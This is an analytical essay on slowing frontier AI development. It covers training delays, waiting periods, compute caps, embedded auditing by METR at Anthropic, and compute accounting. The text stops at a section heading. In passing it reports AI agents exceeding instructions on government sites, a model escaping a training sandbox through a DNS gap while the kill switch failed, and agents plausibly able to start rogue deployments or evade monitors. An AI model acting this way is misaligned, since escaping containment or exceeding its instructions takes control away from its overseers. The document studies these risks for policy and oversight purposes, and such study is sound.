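Delaying only a training run builds up a software overhang, because researchers go on finding better algorithms and better data while the run waits.

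Suppose algorithmic progress triples what a company gets from the same compute each year (another invented rate). A run that starts six months late then gets about 1.7 times as much from its chips as it would have on the original date, so the model is stronger than the one the company first planned. The delay merges two smaller steps in capability into a larger one, so tests of the previous model are a poorer guide to the new one. Lifland worries that the unused algorithms could also spread, by theft or otherwise, to developers who are not under a delay.

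*Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts' analysis of limits on training compute, gives two conditions that must both hold for an overhang to end in a burst of progress. First, the limit must end suddenly or somebody must evade it. Second, developers must be able to catch up most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. A regulator can make the first condition less likely to hold by lifting the limit gradually. Whether the second holds depends largely on the type of limit. If a rule only delays training runs, experiments continue and developers can recover most of the lost ground. A compute cap slows the experiments, so fewer improvements accumulate.

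### What a compute cap does to the pace

In Gan's economic model, the pace of capabilities research varies with the square root of its compute, so halving the share of compute a company gives to that research only reduces the pace to 71% of its original level. If total compute stayed constant, an 18-month programme would take 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. If total compute doubled every six months, the delay would be 4.1 months, because the slowed company would have more chips by the time it did the later work.

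A 15% cap cuts the research share of Larsen and Dean's illustrative company from 64% to less than a quarter of that, which by the square-root rule reduces its pace to just under half. The earlier example, in which three months of training took nearly thirteen, assumed that work slows in proportion to compute. That assumption is reasonable for a single training run of fixed size, but it overstates the slowdown for research as a whole. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates, because the cap also covers the compute that runs AI research agents.

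A cap on the share of compute weakens as the company grows, because the same percentage allows more compute. If total compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute did between mid-2025 and mid-2026, 15% of the total will equal the original 64% after about twelve and a half months. The company will then be roughly a year behind where it would have been without the cap. If compute doubled once a year, the delay would be about two years.

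Limiting research to a fixed amount of compute avoids this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests the difference is large. In its model, growth in the length of task that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grew half as fast, a doubling time of three and a half months would go back to seven. Taken literally, the model implies that a fixed limit on compute would stop this growth altogether. But it assumes that better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments, which rules out AI researchers speeding up their own progress without more chips. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a fixed cap would perform in that scenario, which is the one many supporters of pacing fear most.

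### The AI Futures estimates

The AI Futures Project has made numerical estimates for all three levers using its model of takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up. The estimates refer to two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. The November update forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

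| Restriction | Conditions assumed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Applies throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Applies from January 2027 to every incremental improvement | About 2 months to the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
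| Compute cap of 15% | Applies from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The figures for the pretraining delay and the waiting periods come from Lifland, and the figure for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it a rough estimate. All of Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the 60- to 90-day wait come from wide distributions. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, although the generous assumption about incremental improvements tends to raise it.

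The waiting periods delay the second milestone by more than their own length, which fits the arithmetic above. By then several models have each had to wait, and the later waits add more delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results broadly agree with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because any mistake in the takeoff model would affect both.

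In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days, and by 2.1 days when it is 60. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The ratio seems to fall as the wait gets longer, so the required wait could be longer still. A wait of that length is much closer to the six and nine months that others have proposed than to Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

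The forecasts have shifted by more than most of these estimated delays. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November all of the forecasters expected one in 2027. A change in the expected date doesn't necessarily change the gap between a paced and an unpaced world by the same amount, so the estimated delays may be more stable than the dates. The estimates are best for comparing levers, and it would be unwise to write a law that depended on a 90-day wait producing a delay of exactly five months.

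### The delays of 2026

Two companies held back training in 2026, in ways these estimates only partly cover. OpenAI was first, halting reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives a different trigger, based on OpenAI's incident report. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website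 names into addresses, and the kill switch failed.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. The pause had a condition for ending but no fixed length, which suits an incident whose cause the company is still investigating. But OpenAI alone judged when it was confident enough. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had an unreleased model that predicted text even better, so the pause was at most a short interruption in its progress.

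Anthropic's delay, from November to January, had a minimum length, and no incident prompted it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before announcing the delay, raising $81 billion. A newly listed company has a lot to lose if it appears to fall behind.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is compatible with this because he is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and most of the research towards them continues during the delay. A delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead while giving the rest of the world very little extra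 time.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic actually gave anything up. It might have finished pretraining some new models and been about to spend its compute on post-training anyway. Anthropic's own loss figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, since the company had an unreleased model from November that was stronger than anything it had released. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, notes that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That move might matter more than the six weeks, because it would slow software progress as well as the training run. Outsiders would need to see how Anthropic used its compute between November and January to know who is right.

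### What the time is for

In his September essay, Amodei lists alignment work and public deliberation as uses for the time, and in his November essay he adds security. Testing also takes time. Each of the four has its own timetable, and some levers suit it better than others.

Security is the best reason for delaying a training run, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. During a waiting period after training, the finished model is in the data centre and could be stolen. Six weeks is probably enough to close known security holes and reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Replacing hardware or rebuilding a network to keep out a foreign intelligence service would take much longer.

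Testing needs a finished or nearly finished model, so a waiting period before use is a natural time to do it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a period. When a developer wants to use a version of a model, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. It must then test that version for a minimum period before anyone in the company may use it for other work. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that is already causing harm.

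Training could continue while the tests ran. annawang considered blocking training too, but expected that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and that an overhang would build up.

The minimum would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents, memory or very long tasks, take longer to appear. This seems right, since a tester can't watch an agent carry out a month-long project in ten days. OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so a short test might have found the message board but missed what it led to.

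Nobody knows how long alignment research will take. A company can repair a specific fault in weeks, but a method that works reliably on models much more capable than today's might take years. Progress depends on the amount of effort as well as the number of months. Gan cites Anthropic figures that put safety at about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% of all compute makes safety knowledge grow about a fifth faster, so a year of research at the higher share produces as much as about fourteen and a half months at the lower one. A slowdown that leaves the safety teams as small as before wastes some of the time it adds.

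Public decisions take the longest, and developers have the least control over them. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy. A year is a short time to write a law, set up an agency and hire people who can judge frontier models. The extra time also helps only if governments want to use it, and they may not. Condon reports that after meeting China's president in September, Donald Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

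### How Gan's model turns time into risk

Gan's model follows one AI company through a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The chance of it in any month is the hazard:

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

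The danger from the current model lasts as long as it is the best one, because continued use creates repeated chances for harm. The danger from advancing comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains that slower development spreads the same advances over more months, which adds exposure to each model without reducing the danger from advancing. Delay lowers the total danger only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime.

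Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Shifting compute from customers to early safety research lowers H to 0.71 and the chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, but the shift delays no new capability. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the same shift lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the shift roughly halves H.

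So in this model a company can cut the risk considerably without any delay. This supports Amodei's view that developers' choices affect the size of the danger, but the result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which Gan had to assume because nobody has measured it. The assumption comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the danger falls from 75% to 40% under a regime based on safety cases. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and acknowledges that this is a modelling choice. This choice implies that one year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two thirds of all later danger.

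That rate is optimistic. Gan's main version also assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value as models become more capable, and that the danger ends when takeoff does. Lessons from today's models may well fail on much stronger ones, and then the extra compute and months would both achieve less. The risk also depends on how long takeoff lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, considers a pause by the leading country alone, starting at the best possible moment and with safety research continuing. It estimates a 29% chance of global catastrophe if takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and 49% if it would last 36 months.

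Gan finds that a company should do extra safety work early, since early knowledge protects against everything that follows. Amodei's argument about 2023 supports the opposite conclusion, because he thinks research on weak models teaches people little. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly warns that pausing too early freezes development when safety work achieves least, and favors limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as it learns more. These positions can be reconciled, because Gan's result holds unless safety research quickly becomes more productive as models improve, and Amodei believes it has. If its productivity is still rising this way, some of the delay should come later, when better models are available to study.

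### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, while Lifland thinks many years are needed. Lifland doubts that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement.

Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk should be. At Gan's rate of safety progress, and ignoring any danger during the delay itself, a starting risk of 75% would fall to about 39% after one year and 16% after two, but would take nearly five years to reach 1%. A starting risk of 25% would fall below 4% after two years and reach 1% after a little over three. RogerDearnaley says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15 to 25%. So Amodei and Lifland could agree on how fast safety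 research progresses and still want very different amounts of time.

They probably disagree about that rate as well. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong, while Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI for safety research nebulous. Nobody can settle this yet, because it depends on whether methods developed on today's models still work on much more capable ones.

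The fixed delays Amodei has proposed look too short even for his own target. AI Futures estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain 3.5 to 5 months, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add a year or two. The 15% compute cap comes closest, at about a year. Amodei also proposes capability thresholds, which could hold a model back for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. That might be much longer than 90 days, or no time at all, depending on who judges the safeguards and how strictly.

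Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, which may be the most useful part of the proposal. If ten days of testing is still turning up new problems on the ninth day, the agency has good reason to require thirty. A company that has to wait longer will want to know why, so the agency would need to see for itself the tests and the work done during the wait.

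## Auditing from inside the company

A company at a checkpoint produces most of the evidence about its own model, and it has a lot to gain from passing. Before anyone relies on that evidence, an auditor must confirm that the company ran its tests as described and on the model it intends to use. The auditor must also check that safeguards such as monitoring software work in daily use, and that the company hasn't left out a result that would change the decision.

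### What outside testing misses

A tester who uses a finished model over the internet, as a customer would, can learn a good deal about how it responds, within the limits of such tests. But the company could be serving a different version from the one its researchers use. A registered hash of the weights helps only if somebody checks on the company's own machines that the model running there matches the hash. The tester also can't see whether staff read the monitor's alarms, or whether the company trained the model to write reasoning that the monitor would pass.

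Omissions are the hardest kind of misreporting to find. If a model fails a test half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one pass, and a company can report only that pass without saying anything false. An auditor who picks tests at random from the company's list may find some that the company described wrongly, but will never find one that is missing from the list. To find missing tests, the auditor needs a second record that nobody prepared for the audit, such as the data centre's log of jobs, because every test uses some compute.

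Anthropic's risk reports provide two milder examples. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

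The other example is the August report, whose public and private versions Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but a regulator with a limit at two would want to know how close the company was.

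Outsiders can try to estimate from published figures how much AI speeds up a company's research. Anthropic disclosed that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could get done (Kwa 2026). The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with it. Someone with access to the code could check the assumption.

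### What employee-like access adds

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to employees. Under Amodei's proposed law, which Lifland quotes and supports, embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that the practices "operate as described".

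Checking whether a company kept a safety commitment is a separate job from judging whether the commitment was adequate. Suppose a company promises that someone will look at every serious alarm within an hour. An evaluator can compare the times in the alarm log with the times when staff opened each case, which is tedious but fairly conclusive. Whether an hour is soon enough depends on how much damage an AI agent could do in that time, and two competent evaluators might disagree about that.

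The best way to test a safeguard is to attack it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected production, but METR had not verified this. At a checkpoint, the evaluators would need to repeat the attack.

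Brinsa points out that inside access also let METR learn when each Anthropic model became available to most employees, including models the company never released. A waiting period would normally start around that time, and an evaluator could search the usage records for anyone who used the new model to work on its successor before the period ended.

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because most employees of a large company can't see most of its secrets. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, provides a more useful benchmark, reporting that METR's staff got roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. An evaluator probably can't expect more from a voluntary arrangement, but METR would presumably miss anything the company kept from that team.

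### How far the comparison with banks goes

Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Like auditors inside an AI company, these supervisors spend a long time in one firm, see confidential records and judge whether the firm controls its risks. Their continuing presence also makes it harder for the firm to tidy up before an inspection.

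A bank supervisor usually works for a public authority that can demand records and order the bank to change its behaviour, but Anthropic's evaluators work at the company's invitation. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it will keep that sort of discretion until a law removes it. Bank supervisors also have decades of rules about capital and accounting to apply. They can still fail, as they did when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

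METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the lack of rules is the bigger problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. For now, she wants outside groups to act more like scientists than auditors, forming their own hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them.

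This is a strong objection to auditing a safety case, but it applies much less to the simpler pacing rules. An evaluator with the right records could today check claims such as "We will not start pretraining before January" and "nobody will use this model for capabilities research for 14 days". So embedded evaluators could enforce a waiting period well before anyone agrees on what makes a model safe.

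### How METR assesses a company

METR developed its methods by reviewing companies' documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and sent the company an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions the argument depended on. It then asked for more detail, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR graded each main claim on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

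Anthropic fixed some of the problems before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues, and the final version listed three. Such revisions improve the report but hide how good the company's first attempt was. For the February 2026 report, METR published reviews of both the original and the expected revision, and recommended the review of the original.

Reviewing a company's report on one model reveals little about what else the company is running. METR (2025) therefore planned regular assessments of each company as a whole. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI.

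METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is planned, so it can also cover models that companies never release.

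Anthropic began the next stage on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. But Anthropic can still require redactions, and if the evidence for a conclusion is redacted, people who doubt the conclusion may not be persuaded.

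### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's 5 November report shows what this combination produces. METR wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

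METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and got more access than it expected. It didn't ask for or receive the unreleased models, so it audited records and talked to people but didn't test any new models.

METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", where the goal is clear and somebody can grade the result. Most but not all of the team supported it.

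The public part of the evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the estimates in this range came from versions that fitted the data about equally well.

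Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later rate look fast. A law that limited a company to its "historical" pace would therefore have to specify which dates count, and the company would have a reason to argue for a fast period.

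METR's guess that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the present acceleration rests on less public evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly gave these estimates little weight, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run it.

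#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included intermediate measures of research progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

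The consequences differ from one finding to the next.

| METR's finding | Public support | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | AECI trends, with several alternative analyses | Some acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Interviews and informal polls; other evidence redacted | METR believes it after seeing more than the reader can |
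| Nothing yet seen would prevent further acceleration | Analysis of bottlenecks redacted | Little, except by trusting METR |

Tadepalli's argument that AI's share is below half is a good example of a dispute that the public version can't settle. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute had stayed on its earlier trend, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic had also doubled its research compute relative to that trend, doubling research labour would be enough. A reader who knew how much research compute had grown could tell which case applied. Even with all the evidence, though, a reader might still be unsure, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

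There are still reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. METR also published the analyses that pointed to a much smaller effect. This is decent evidence that METR worked honestly, but it doesn't show that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

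#### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's August report using what METR had learned. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger claim from Cotra, who said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

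A company and its auditor may agree about the present danger and still disagree about whether the rule applies. Under a pacing law, whether the company had to stop would depend on how that disagreement was resolved. If the limit were twofold acceleration and the estimate could plausibly be 1.3 or 3, even an honest auditor couldn't say whether the company had exceeded the limit. The law would have to specify whether a company must stop when the estimate is that uncertain.

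### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Anthropic says evaluators should know how tests go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part well. According to its About METR page, it relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses.

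Operational independence is harder to achieve. METR can't assess a company that won't let it in, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After the four-company pilot, METR said it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions in order to keep good relationships. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

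Auditors can also have more ordinary conflicts of interest. One member of the November team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Such conflicts will recur because frontier companies most want to hire the people best able to audit them. Barring auditors from joining the company for a year or two after an audit would help, but it might also discourage good people from becoming auditors.

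The consulting company Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI is safe to buy.

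Anthropic chose all these evaluators itself, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A public agency could instead collect a levy from every frontier company and assign the auditors. The companies would still pay, but none could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. Governments may lack the knowledge to choose well, so they would probably start with the same few organisations.

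### What the auditor may publish

Companies have given up some control over publication, though unevenly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined Anthropic's August misalignment findings. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. METR had agreed the terms of that review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements. In the earlier pilot, none of the four companies could veto the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

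Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy a safety method that works, and scientists with no stake in the company could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also judge whether the auditor investigated carefully or favored the company, which they can't do if the auditor publishes only a verdict.

Secrecy is unusually well justified here because publishing how Anthropic sped up its research might help other developers speed up theirs, which would undermine pacing. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made roughly this argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is much weaker for evidence about alignment or monitoring, where society gains if competitors copy what works. A rule could reasonably allow more redaction of evidence about research speedups than of evidence about alignment or monitoring.

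METR already has a way of judging redactions. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to assess their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found those redactions fairly small and justified on balance. The redactions a year later were far heavier, which suggests that companies withhold more as auditors get closer to the information competitors most want.

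The full report could be shared with selected readers without being published. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see it and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A less confrontational approach would be to give it to a second auditor, solely to check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions. Competitors would learn nothing, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second auditor would make much better use of the evidence if the first had left tests that others could run.

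### Levels of assurance

METR's reviews for companies range from reading a single document to maintaining a continuing presence, and how much METR can establish varies accordingly.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Whether the argument holds if the stated facts are true |
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | The report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Whether the company's account is consistent and reasonably complete |
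| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, and company information | How the models behave in METR's own tests at that time |
| Research speed assessment, August to October 2026 | Internal measurements and staff, but not unreleased models | An independent estimate from the company's records |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk team can see | Whether the company keeps to its practices over time |

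All of these assume that the company is broadly honest. Someone determined to deceive METR could run a secret project on separate machines and keep it out of the records that evaluators see. To rule that out, auditors would need records that the company can't alter and the right to inspect any machine without notice. That much intrusion probably isn't justified for a voluntary commitment to wait 14 days, but it might be for a limit that costs a company billions of dollars or that a foreign government has to trust.

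Auditors should state their level of assurance at the top of the report by specifying what they saw and what they had to take on trust. METR does much of this in its summaries of redactions. News coverage tends to include only the conclusion.

### The number of auditors and the time they need

METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one broad question at one company. If six companies each developed four models a year that needed a check of similar size, the 24 audits would take about 660 person-weeks, or some 14 people working full time for 46 weeks. If each of the four kinds of evidence needed the same effort, the work would take about 57 people. METR lists 25 technical staff. These figures are rough, since later audits should go faster once the evaluators know the company, but no organisation of METR's present size could do this alone.

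*The situation we are in*, a Substack essay, quotes someone at METR who describes it and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough and to answer all the requests from companies and governments. The planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture is at least $400 million a year, which could pay for hundreds of evaluators, but it would take time to develop that many people who understand both how to train a frontier model and how a test of one can mislead.

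AI can do part of an audit. METR used free model access from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. But an auditor who relies on Claude to examine Claude's developer could be misled if the model is subtly unreliable or biased towards one answer. Repeating the important analyses with another company's model would be an easy precaution.

Audits are limited by time as much as by people. The fieldwork at Anthropic lasted 78 days, and METR published a week later. An audit of that length would fit inside a 90-day waiting period but not a 60-day one, let alone the 14-day one Anthropic is trying. An embedded team can shorten the audit by learning the company's systems beforehand and following a model throughout its training, whereas auditors who arrive only when the model is finished will spend much of a short waiting period locating records.

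Adding auditors also gives attackers more places to steal secrets from. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. To limit leaks by its own staff, METR uses six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames (METR, 2026). When auditors must work on the company's own equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, fewer copies of confidential material exist outside the company, but the company can also see more of what its auditors are looking at.

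### How a weak audit shows

Readers can often recognise a weak audit without seeing the hidden evidence. One sign is that the auditor got access too late to affect the decision. Sixteen weeks after 15 July, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of that date might have crossed an early warning threshold. This was useful for accountability, but a 90-day waiting period would already have ended. At a checkpoint, the auditor has to report before the company goes ahead.

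If an audit report is heavily redacted, readers can't check its conclusion and have to rely on the auditor's judgment, though the redactions don't necessarily mean that the company has something to hide. A pacing rule could put the burden of late access and missing records on the company by not letting it pass until the auditor has seen enough to give an opinion. Financial auditors can similarly decline to give an opinion on a client's accounts if the client withholds important records, and investors treat that as a warning.

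A narrow scope is easier to miss, because a report may include little about questions the auditor never got to answer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that the question is open. Under a compute cap, how a company divides its compute would be the main question, and a company that could withdraw it from the audit could in effect ignore the cap.

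## Accounting for computing power

Suppose a company promises not to use its newest model for capabilities research for 90 days, and an evaluator in its offices confirms that nobody there did. The company could still have broken the promise using chips in a rented data centre that the evaluator doesn't know about. Delayed training runs and compute caps have the same weakness, because the work they forbid also requires chips.

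Lifland concludes that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on compute accounting. He proposes a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports what it used its compute for and an independent auditor checks the report. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a September post that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. This seems right, because chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, while research ideas are hard to detect until someone tests them.

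### Visible chips and hidden chips

Lifland explains that an auditor has to establish both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. These two checks need different evidence.

In an invented example, a company declares 500,000 identical chips, which provide 168 million chip-hours over two weeks. The company's records show 154 million hours of work and 11 million hours of idleness, which leaves 3 million hours, or 1.8%, unexplained. The auditor can investigate that gap and check whether the code for a sample of recorded jobs matches the job descriptions. But if the company left another 50,000 chips off its list, the totals would look the same, because those chips' hours would be missing from both the available hours and the recorded hours. To find them, the auditor has to look at chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use and payments to contractors.

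A company could get extra compute from many sources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A company could rent some of the rest, but renting enough to matter would leave a trail of contracts and large payments. Within one country, the search for hidden compute therefore resembles a financial audit. The search is much harder when the data centres are abroad and the host government doesn't want inspectors.

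### From job records to a published report

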